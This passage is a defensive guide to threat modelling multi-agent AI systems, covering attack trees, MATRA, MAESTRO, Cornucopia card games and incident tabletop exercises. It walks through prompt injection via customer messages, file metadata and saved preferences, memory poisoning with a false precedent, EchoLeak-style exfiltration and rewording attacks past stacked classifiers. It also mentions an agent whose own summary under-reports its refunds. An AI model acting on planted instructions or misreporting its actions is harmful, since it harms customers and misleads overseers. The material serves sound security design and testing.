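   │       ├─ A1. in the customer's message
   │       ├─ A2. in an attached file's metadata
   │       └─ A3. in a saved customer preference
   ├─ B. The instruction reaches the transaction agent
   │    └─ AND
   │       ├─ B1. a route exists, directly or through knowledge
   │       └─ B2. the instruction survives the journey
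   ├─ C. The transaction agent makes the change
   │    └─ AND
   │       ├─ C1. it accepts the other agent's word
   │       └─ C2. no code checks the call before it runs
   └─ D. The supervisor does not stop the change
        └─ OR
           ├─ D1. it only keeps a log
           └─ D2. a person approves without checking properly
```

Two changes make the tree suitable for calculation. The first joins the parts of branch B with AND instead of Schneider's OR, because the attacker needs both a route and an instruction that survives it. The second removes his optional fifth branch, in which the damage spreads before anyone notices. That spread would make the attack worse, but the attacker can change the address without it.

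### Labelling the branches

The team then labels the branches with risks from the OWASP list. Most labels in this table come from Schneider's slides, and the last column lists a suggested control for each branch.

| Branch | Zone | OWASP risk | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Instruction in the message | Inputs | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Screen messages for instructions |
| A3. Instruction in a preference | Memory | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Accept only fixed values |
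| B. Instruction passes between agents | Messages | ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forbid triage to give transaction instructions |
| C1. Transaction accepts another agent's word | Messages | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Check in code that the logged-in customer owns the account |
| D2. Careless approval | Tools | ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Show the original request beside the proposed change |

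The team can use the labels to find OWASP's advice on each risk and to help prepare for certification. In May 2026 OWASP published a mapping from its ten risks to AIUC-1, a standard under which independent auditors certify AI agents. OWASP warns that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", so meeting a listed requirement does not prove that the team has dealt with the risk.

Schneider compared the mapping with the July 2026 version of AIUC-1 and found gaps that affect this system. The standard makes signed messages between agents optional and does not require a way to shut down a compromised agent. If a company later removes every control its auditor does not ask for, it could remove one that blocks an attack in its attack tree. Schneider suggests recording beside each of these controls which branch of the tree it blocks.

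### Calculating with the tree

If the branches are independent, the team can combine their probabilities with two formulas:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the chance that every alternative fails. *ATAG* (2025), a method that draws attack graphs for agent applications, similarly uses multiplication, so a step's risk score depends on the product of the scores of everything the step requires.

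Suppose the shop's team guesses that a planted instruction gets past triage 15% of the time when it is in a message, 10% when it is in a file and 5% when it is in a saved preference. A route to the transaction agent exists, and the instruction arrives intact half the time. The transaction agent accepts it 60% of the time, with no further check. The supervisor requires human approval, and the reviewer wrongly approves 20% of such changes.

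- A = 1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 27%
- B = 1 × 0.50 = 50%
- C = 0.60 × 1 = 60%
- D = 1 − (1 × 0.80) = 20%

A single attempt that uses all three ways in then has about a 1.6% chance of completing the whole attack (0.273 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20). An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

The team can now change one value at a time and recalculate:

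| Change | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Remove metadata from attached files | 1.2% |
| Reviewers approve everything | 8.2% |
| Code blocks every route from triage to transaction | 0% |

Removing the metadata helps only a little because the attacker still has two other ways in. Blocking the routes stops the attack because the AND in the tree makes branch B necessary. The zero covers only the paths in this tree, and an attacker may find one that nobody drew. The shop would also need another way to handle genuine address changes, such as a form that customers complete after logging in.

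### When two controls fail together

Adding a second control reduces risk less than multiplication suggests if both controls have the same weakness. Schneider's slides mention a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail, meant to hold the agent to its original goal, that blocks about 70%. Their bypass rates are therefore 15% and 30%. The chance that an attack gets past both is:

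P(both fail) = P(classifier fails) × P(guardrail fails, given that the classifier failed)

If the controls fail independently, the guardrail misses 30% of the attacks that get past the classifier, so 4.5% of all attacks get through (0.15 × 0.30). If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the guardrail, 15% get through (0.15 × 1), the same as without the guardrail.

Two controls that check the same text are quite likely to fail on the same input. In experiments by Lazer and colleagues, an instruction worded as a routine audit step succeeded against three of the four frameworks. Such an instruction might get past both a classifier and a guardrail, and an attacker can keep rewording it until it does.

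When the attacker has alternative ways in, dependence between them instead lowers the overall chance of success. If a wording that gets past triage in one channel works in all three, and one that fails in one fails in all, the attacker gains nothing by trying every channel. In the extreme case, the chance for branch A falls from 27% to 15%, the rate for the best single channel. A team that assumes independence throughout can therefore overestimate the chance of success in some parts of its tree and underestimate it in others.

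All these rates are guesses until someone tests them. Schneider gives his two figures as illustrations, and his slides cite no measurements for them. To find out whether two controls fail together, a team has to run the same attacks through both. If the individual rates are right, about 9 of 200 attacks would get past both controls when they fail independently, and about 30 when they fail together.

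### Asking what happens if a control fails

Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority branch. For the shop, pairing a text classifier with an ownership check in the account service would be better than using two classifiers, because rewording an instruction does not change who owns an account.

For each control, the team then asks what would happen if an attacker bypassed it, if someone configured it wrongly, or if the attacker knew how it worked. Three questions are particularly useful here:

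- **What if the ban covers only direct messages?** The triage agent could still pass the instruction to the knowledge agent, which could pass it to the transaction agent. The code must therefore track where a request began as well as which agent sent it last.
- **What if the supervisor remembers the planted text?** It could affect later customers. Schneider recommends starting each customer's session with a clean context and protecting long-term memory from unapproved changes.
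- **What if reviewers approve requests out of habit?** Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny automatically when the approval rate exceeds 95%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. If one request in a thousand is fraudulent, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The shop would learn more by occasionally putting known bad requests in the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

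The method also includes the lethal trifecta check, but that covers only data theft and so cannot rule out an unauthorised account change.

### Turning two findings into tests

Schneider's slides end with a checklist of questions about the boundaries between zones. Under the checklist, a team that cannot answer "yes" has a gap. But one question is whether an exposed agent can directly instruct a highly privileged one, where "yes" is the dangerous answer. A test avoids this ambiguity by specifying exactly what the system should refuse.

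The shop's team could write these two tests, using test accounts A and B:

| | Triage instructs transaction | Instruction saved as a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Using the triage agent's identity, send the transaction agent a correctly formatted request to change the email address on account B | From account A, ask the system to save "my account changes are already approved" as a contact preference |
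| Expected refusal | Code around the transaction agent rejects the request before it can call a tool | The preference store rejects everything except "email", "phone" and "post" |
| Evidence | The log records the refusal, and account B has not changed | The log records the refusal, and the stored preference has not changed |
| Request that must still work | The owner of account B logs in and changes the address through the form | The owner of account A chooses "post" |

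In one version of the triage test, the tester sends the message directly, with no model involved, to check whether the rule works. Because the rule is fixed code, a few attempts for each type of message and each route are enough.

The tester then submits the planted ticket as a customer would and resubmits it many times with different wordings. If the triage agent ignores the instruction, it sends no forbidden message, so that attempt does not test the rule.

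As with ServiceNow's agents, testing each agent separately is not enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a case in which a help-desk agent passes a contaminated summary to a billing agent, and testing either agent alone would reveal only routine tickets or routine refunds.

The team can replace the guesses in its tree with the results. If planted messages get past triage in 40 of 200 attempts, the rate for A1 becomes 20% instead of 15%. The team should repeat the session when it adds an agent, a tool or a data source, since any of these can create a route missing from the tree.

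### MATRA: starting from business harm

Schneider's method starts from the places where an attacker can enter. MATRA starts from the harm that the business most wants to avoid and works backwards, in four stages:

1. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram and lists the assets, such as databases and login credentials.
2. The system's owners rate the harm, as low, moderate or high, if each asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
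3. The analyst builds an attack tree for each serious harm.
4. The analyst estimates how likely each attack is and combines this with the harm to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

In the shop's session, the customer service manager would rate the harm from unauthorised changes to account records. Account takeover would then get its own tree even if nobody had thought of an evil user story about it. MATRA also covers accidents, such as the transaction agent misreading a request and changing the wrong account.

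To estimate the likelihood of an attack, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires, then judges how well existing controls would stop it. MATRA combines these estimates without multiplying probabilities. For each of the attacker's objectives, the analyst uses the likelihood of the most likely method. The likelihood of the whole attack is the lowest of these values, because the attacker must achieve every objective.

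This rule would give 15% for the shop's invented percentages, compared with 1.6% from multiplication, although MATRA itself uses only low, moderate and high. Taking the lowest value for an AND amounts to assuming that the steps succeed or fail together, which guards against overconfidence in combined controls. But taking the highest value for an OR assumes that extra ways in don't make an attack more likely. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderately likely paths interact, so they also examine the full set of possible attacks.

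The researchers applied MATRA to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer. In their example, a developer runs an online booking service and uses the agent to answer customers' emails and query the live database. They identified nine harmful outcomes, rated eight of them high for business impact, and analysed three of the nine in detail.

| Harm | Cause | Default risk | Risk with added controls |
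|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Instructions in a customer's email | 9 | 9 with a sandbox; 3 with a list of allowed email recipients and filtering of links in replies |
| Booking service unavailable | Instructions on a web page make the agent run a very heavy query | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
| Booking records corrupted | The model makes a mistake | 6 | 3 with a read-only database login |

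The sandbox did not lower the risk of data theft because the agent's messaging tool ran outside it. The agent could still email the records to an attacker, or put them in an image address that Telegram would load automatically, much as in EchoLeak. A team whose threat model showed the shell command as the only way for data to leave would have thought the sandbox was enough.

These scores are expert judgements, so the fall from 9 to 3 is a prediction that a tester would need to confirm. The score for corrupted records may be too high, because MATRA gives each harm its highest impact rating across all causes. The OpenClaw assessment rates accidental damage to the database as only moderate, and using that rating would reduce the default risk from 6 to 4.

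The read-only login also has a drawback that the score leaves out. In the example, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent mistakenly cancels paid ones too. A read-only login would prevent that mistake, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it, which would let the agent do the job.

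MATRA has so far covered only a single agent. Van hamme and colleagues say it may need extensions to follow an attack from one agent to another, which the shop's team has to do.

### MAESTRO: checking every layer

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. In the shop's system, these could include:

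| Layer | Possible threat |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger in the model changes its behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | An attacker alters the help documents |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker takes over the server that runs the agents |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Someone changes the logs to hide an attack, or the logs expose customers' data |
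| 6. Security and compliance | Nobody can explain why an automated security check allowed an action |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | A fake agent poses as the knowledge agent |

The team divides the system into layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross them. It scores the threats, plans its response and monitors the system as it changes. Schneider uses the layers as a final check on coverage. For the shop, the team would use this check to ask about the hosting and the logs, which the trace of the planted ticket barely covered.

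Huang's advice on particular designs could lead the shop's team to the wrong control. For systems with several agents, he warns about attackers who intercept messages or impersonate an agent, and recommends secure communication and mutual authentication. Neither would stop the planted ticket, because the genuine triage agent sends the instruction over the proper channel. His list of cross-layer threats also includes goals that go wrong in one agent and spread to others, so a team that completes the cross-layer step is more likely to find the attack.

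In *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, Onofri (2025) recommends MAESTRO for systems with several agents, but warns against importing ready-made threat models without validating the results.

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies MAESTRO to applications built on Google's protocol for communication between agents, and *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies it to a protocol that lets agents make payments. TITO, the code scanner that Leath and Huang describe, covers only the first three of MAESTRO's layers because the others depend largely on information outside the code.

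Assigning a threat to a layer can be difficult, so *Beyond the Mandate* uses its own rules, such as choosing layer 1 only when the threat depends on the model's behaviour. Without such rules, two teams could label the same threat differently, and their counts for each layer would not be comparable.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested some of their MAESTRO findings on a prototype agent that monitors network traffic. They put memory manipulation in layer 1 in one table and layer 3 in another. They scored ten threats by multiplying likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, each rated from 1 to 3. Overloading the agent scored 27, the maximum, and memory manipulation scored 12.

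To test the overload threat, the researchers replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second. The agent's dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds. One passage says that the interval rose to as much as 13 seconds under attack, but another says that it grew by a factor of about 13. The researchers also report confirming memory poisoning by altering the agent's log history.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO is practical and argue that STRIDE cannot deal adequately with agents. Their tests give little support for the claim about STRIDE, because STRIDE has categories for both threats they confirmed, denial of service and tampering with stored data.

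## The OWASP Cornucopia card game and other tabletop exercises

Schneider's method and MATRA both depend on people who can think of an attack. Developers who have never attacked an agent may see no weaknesses in an accurate diagram of one. Card games for threat modelling prompt them with cards that each describe a threat, and the player who holds a card has to say how that threat could happen in the system under review. In another kind of tabletop exercise, participants rehearse their response to an attack that has already succeeded.

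### From Elevation of Privilege to the Agentic AI suit

According to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, Adam Shostack created the card game Elevation of Privilege in 2010 after hearing the researcher Laurie Williams describe her game Protection Poker. He named his game after the last category of STRIDE. Colin Watson based OWASP Cornucopia on Shostack's game in 2012, at first for online shops. Others have since made versions for privacy, cloud systems and machine learning.

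The Companion Edition, which adds an Agentic AI suit, came out in May 2026. Sydseter (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary Edition of OWASP Cornucopia*, credits the suit to Adrian Sroka, who mapped its threats to STRIDE and to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, among other lists. The other five new suits cover large language models, cloud systems, DevOps (the automated building and release of software), website front ends and automated attacks.

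Sydseter explains in *Introducing a OWASP Game for threat modeling Agentic AI, Cloud, Devops, Frontend* that a team can add a companion suit to the main deck for web applications or replace one of that deck's suits with it. A team building an agent has good reason to keep the web suits too. The ServiceNow flaw of January 2026 began with a shared secret and a missing password check, and a session limited to agent threats could have missed both.

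### How a round works

In a version of the rules that predates the Companion Edition, a game of Cornucopia starts with a data-flow diagram of the application. Three to six people play, drawn from architects, developers, testers and business staff, and at least one of them knows application security fairly well. Ideally, someone who isn't playing keeps the record. The group removes the jokers and a few low cards so that everyone gets a hand of the same size, then deals the rest.

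1. A player chosen at random leads with any card except a trump. The trump suit is itself called Cornucopia.
2. The player reads the card aloud and explains how the threat could apply to the application, or why it could not.
3. If the group agrees that the attack would work and that the team could act on it, the player scores a point.
4. The other players do the same in turn. Anyone who holds a card of the suit that was led must play one.
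5. The highest card of that suit wins the round, unless someone has played a trump. The winner scores a point and leads the next round.

During play, players may not propose fixes or dismiss a threat because an existing control is supposed to stop it. The second rule suits agents well. Before EchoLeak, someone reviewing Copilot could have dismissed such an attack by pointing to the link filter and the list of allowed domains, but EchoLeak got past both.

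A high card can win a round whether or not its threat applies, so the final score is a poor measure of who did the best analysis. The record of accepted threats is the useful result. The group accepts threats by agreement, without testing them, so a persuasive player can score with an attack that would fail. Under the basic rules, a threat that appears on no card earns no points, although the rules suggest extra points for especially good contributions.

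The anniversary edition, which combines the main and companion decks, has 158 cards. That fits twelve suits of thirteen cards and two jokers. If each card takes three minutes, six suits take almost four hours and one suit takes about 40 minutes. The rules suggest that teams short of time play a single suit, or one suit a day for about a week.

Afterwards the group reviews the accepted threats alongside the matching security requirements, and writes user stories, specifications and test cases. Sydseter says teams using the web deck can look up each card's requirements in OWASP's standard for verifying web applications. Sroka mapped the agent suit to OWASP's equivalent standard for AI.

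### Two rounds against a refund agent

Suppose the online shop's team plays the game with its refund agent as the target. This example uses two entries from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications in place of cards, and Sroka's cards are worded differently. The diagram shows a chat window, the agent, the order database and the payment service. Customers and support staff both use the agent, and staff may approve refunds after the normal 30-day limit.

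**Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03).** The developer who holds this card first suggests that a thief could steal a customer's password. The security tester replies that this would be a stolen login, and asks what the agent could do that it shouldn't for someone using their own login. The developer then remembers that the agent uses the same service account for customers and staff, so the payment service allows late refunds in every chat. Only the agent's standing instructions reserve these refunds for staff, so a customer who convinces the model that she works for the shop could get one. The group accepts the threat, and the developer scores.

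The player with the **memory and context poisoning (ASI06)** card says it doesn't apply, because the host program deletes each conversation when the chat closes. The customer service manager disagrees, because the agent also keeps notes that nobody had drawn on the diagram. It writes one on every closed complaint and searches them when a similar complaint arrives.

The group adds them and works out an attack in which a customer writes that a manager has confirmed that lost parcels need no proof of loss. The agent saves this as the way it handled the case, then applies it to other people's claims. The manager in the group scores the point, because the rules let another player take it when the holder of a card can't see how the card applies.

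| | Late refund | False precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The payment service refuses a late refund unless the request carries the login of an authorised member of staff | Notes hold only fixed fields copied from the order record, and the payment service requires proof of loss |
| Attack to test | From a customer's chat, claim to be staff and ask for a late refund | Customer A plants the sentence, and in a new session customer B claims without proof |
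| Evidence of success | The payment log shows a refusal | The sentence is not in the notes, and the payment log shows a refusal |
| Request that must still work | A logged-in member of staff approves a late refund | Customer B claims with the carrier's confirmation |

The notes came up in the second round only because the manager knew about them and was in the room. An agent missing from the diagram would be harder to notice, since a platform such as ServiceNow's can bring agents together without anyone drawing a connection between them. Before the session, the team should export the list of active agents, tools and memory stores from the platform and compare it with the diagram.

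A fixed deck helps a group whose members know little about attacks, but it doesn't cover how their own system works. The person who knows the system may not be a security specialist.

### Rehearsing the response

An incident exercise tests a group of people more than a design. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format. A facilitator presents a crisis through "injects", prewritten messages such as an email or a news report. The participants take roles in the organisation and discuss what they would do, and the facilitator reviews their decisions with them afterwards.

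*Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game from Black Hills Information Security, is an incident exercise rather than a design review. Anwar and Liu (2025) explain in *AgentBnB* that players of *Backdoors & Breaches* have to uncover four hidden cards, which represent the stages of an attack that has already happened. They choose investigative procedures and roll a 20-sided die to see whether each one works. In Cornucopia, the players have to come up with the attack themselves.

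The organisers need to decide what the exercise should find out. Brian Donohue, a researcher at Daylight Security, told IT Brew reporter Hurley that many teams hold one because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable outcome. An exercise on the refund agent could test whether the team can cut off its access to payments within 15 minutes and identify every wrongful refund from records that the agent didn't write.

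*Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) lists the usual participants, including an incident commander, security staff, a legal adviser, a communications officer and a senior manager. This exercise also needs the agent's developer and the owner of the payment service. Suppose the shop launched the agent without fixing the notes, and only the facilitator knows that they contain a false precedent.

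| Time | What the facilitator announces | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Finance has found 60 overnight refunds for lost parcels, all without proof. The agent's daily summary lists nine | Which log is independent of the agent? |
| 09:20 | A developer has stopped the agent's program, but another refund has just gone through | Who can revoke the credential, and what else will stop working? |
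| 10:30 | The team has restarted the agent with a new credential, and it has approved another claim without proof | What memory must the team purge, and what must it keep as evidence? |
| 14:00 | The first suspicious refund turns out to be 84 days old | Do the logs go back far enough, and whom must the shop notify? |
| 16:00 | The sales director wants the agent back before the weekend | Who decides, and on what evidence? |

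The daily summary is useless as evidence, because the agent wrote it. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's report of its own actions as a claim and relying on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent can't reach. Here that means the payment service's log, which shows all 60 refunds. It lists them under the shared service account, so the team also needs the host program's record of which chat led to each call. If the agent's account can edit that record, the team has found a fault.

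The refund at 09:20 came from a second copy of the agent that uses the same credential. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern from a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that isolating one machine may not contain an agent because it can reach many connected services. Revoking the credential would stop both copies, but someone must have the authority to do it. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the example of an analyst who detects an intrusion but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. In the shop, the nightly invoices might depend on the same credential, and the only person who can replace it might be on holiday.

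The new credential didn't help at 10:30 because the false precedent was still in the notes. The team has to copy the whole store before deleting anything, or it will destroy the evidence of who planted the text and when. It must then look for later notes that repeat the precedent, since the MemoryDojo experiments showed how planted instructions can spread to new entries. TechRadar's list of other things to look for includes new app authorisations, changes to code repositories and messages left for other agents.

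The 84 days come from a real case. According to TechRadar, OpenAI took that long to notify Australia of a breach by one of its agents, and companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. That would have left a victim six days to save the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, by which time logs of the breach kept for only 90 days would have been deleted.

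Before anyone restarts the agent, the team can submit the planted complaint to a test copy and check that the payment service refuses the claim. Participants in a tabletop exercise only say what they would do, so "we would revoke the token" may describe a procedure that nobody has tried. A live drill on a test account shows whether revocation works and how long it takes.

### The October 2026 practices

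On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The title uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices appear to recommend exercises only in general terms. A lawyer's detailed summary, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lists "drills" among the preparations but does not mention tabletop exercises. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise testing controls and monitors with human and AI attackers, which is practical testing rather than discussion.

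NIST's separate report on its workshop does discuss tabletop exercises. ExecutiveGov says participants discussed exercises on agent failures. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that NIST may use tabletop exercises with a new community of experts to find gaps in its guidance. Neither the discussion nor this possible use amounts to advice that every company with an agent should hold an exercise. According to SecurityWeek, CISA has run its own exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts from government and industry.

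The October practices still cover several of the exercise's questions. According to National Law Review's summary, they call for keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, revoking the credentials an agent accessed, and rebuilding from verified versions of the model, its host program and its tools. Before a restart, the operator should check that monitoring, shutdown and permission limits work, for example by replaying the incident.

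However, the practices apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and their definition of an incident excludes most of the attacks described so far. The agent must have taken "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so EchoLeak, the planted ServiceNow ticket and the shop's false precedent would not qualify. In the exercise, the team doesn't know at 09:00 whether an attacker or the model's own error caused the refunds. Its first decisions are the same in either case, so one rehearsal can cover both.

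### Evidence for design sessions

The main evidence for Cornucopia comes from Admincontrol, a subsidiary of the stock exchange group Euronext. Sydseter, who works there and led the development of the Companion Edition, reports that participants in anonymous surveys since 2023 gave the sessions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.7 for relevance to their jobs. He also reports that Admincontrol's ISO 27001 auditors welcome the method. These results suggest that developers will keep attending, which matters because attendance is voluntary, but they don't measure whether the sessions find serious threats.

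Sydseter also compares how long the company took to resolve findings from its short and large sessions. Findings from the short sessions held every sprint (a development period, typically a few weeks long) took about three months on average to resolve. Some findings from the large annual sessions took nearly three years. He concludes that frequent, short sessions prevent a backlog of security work.

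That is plausible, but the card game may have little to do with the difference. A short session examines a feature that developers are still building, so they can fix problems before its release. Sydseter notes that the three months usually matched the interval between minor releases. An annual session is more likely to raise problems in finished parts of the system, where changes take more work. He doesn't say whether the average includes findings that are still open, and leaving them out would make it look shorter. The time taken to fix known problems also doesn't measure how many problems the group overlooked or how many attacks the fixes prevented.

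Measuring what a session overlooks requires a reference list of threats. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) used such a list to assess 57 master's students who applied STRIDE to conventional software. About one in five of the threats the students reported was wrong, and they missed nearly two-thirds of those on the list. Experienced developers might do better, and a deck of cards might remind them of threats they would otherwise miss. But an agent can also be attacked through its memory and through other agents, which the students did not have to consider. If the result carries over at all, the threats accepted in a session are worth testing, but a threat's absence from the record is very weak evidence that the agent is safe from it.

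### Evidence and costs of incident exercises

Vykopal and colleagues found 140 papers on tabletop exercises in a search that ended in July 2023, and 14 met their criteria for a detailed review. All 14 concern incident exercises or how to prepare them. Only three address how to assess participants or facilitators, and only one of those proposes a structured method, in which observers score participants' behaviour on criteria such as timeliness, accuracy and completeness. Six papers evaluate the exercise itself, mostly through discussion or surveys afterwards, and none reports using a specific research method. The review covers only one publication database, so it may have missed some work.

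Newer studies have not filled the gap. Anwar and Liu built a version of *Backdoors & Breaches* in which language models play the other team members, and tested it with four graduate students. The students said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards. The researchers could not show that the students learned more from it, partly because the knowledge quiz was too easy to reveal an improvement.

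An incident exercise run by an outside firm typically costs $30,000 to $50,000, according to Hays and White, though elsewhere in the paper they say the cost often exceeds $50,000. CISA's planning documents suggest at least three months of preparation. Many companies therefore hold such exercises only once or twice a year, or less often. Hays and White propose short weekly sessions with a language model as the facilitator. They illustrate the idea with sample conversations but don't measure whether the sessions improve a team's response.

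A Cornucopia session needs much less preparation and mainly requires staff time. With five players and a recorder, 40 minutes on one suit adds up to four hours of work. Drawing an accurate diagram beforehand and fixing the problems found will usually take far longer.

### Comparing a session with a test

None of this research establishes whether a tabletop session finds the same flaws in an agent as a penetration test. Sydseter makes no such comparison, and Van hamme and colleagues rated the risks in their MATRA study by expert judgement. The MAESTRO study by Zambare and colleagues comes closest, because the researchers tried some of the threats they had identified on a working prototype. But they tested no others, so their results can't show which threats they missed. The review by Vykopal and colleagues was not designed to find such comparisons, since it excluded papers that used tabletop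 exercises only to evaluate software or IT systems.

A team could run a small comparison itself. One group holds a design session and another tests the same agent, and neither sees the other's findings. Someone then checks every finding on the live system and discards those that don't work. Ecologists use a formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches, and the team can apply it here:

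estimated total flaws = (flaws found by session × flaws found by test) ÷ flaws found by both

If the session finds 12 real flaws, the test finds 10, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 5 = 24. The two lists contain 17 different flaws, so about seven remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that a flaw found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both groups tend to notice the same obvious flaws, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If the session mostly finds missing permission checks while the test mostly finds injections, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. With numbers this small, one more shared flaw would lower the estimate from 24 to 20. The team would learn more from the flaws that appear on only one list, because each is a flaw the other method missed.
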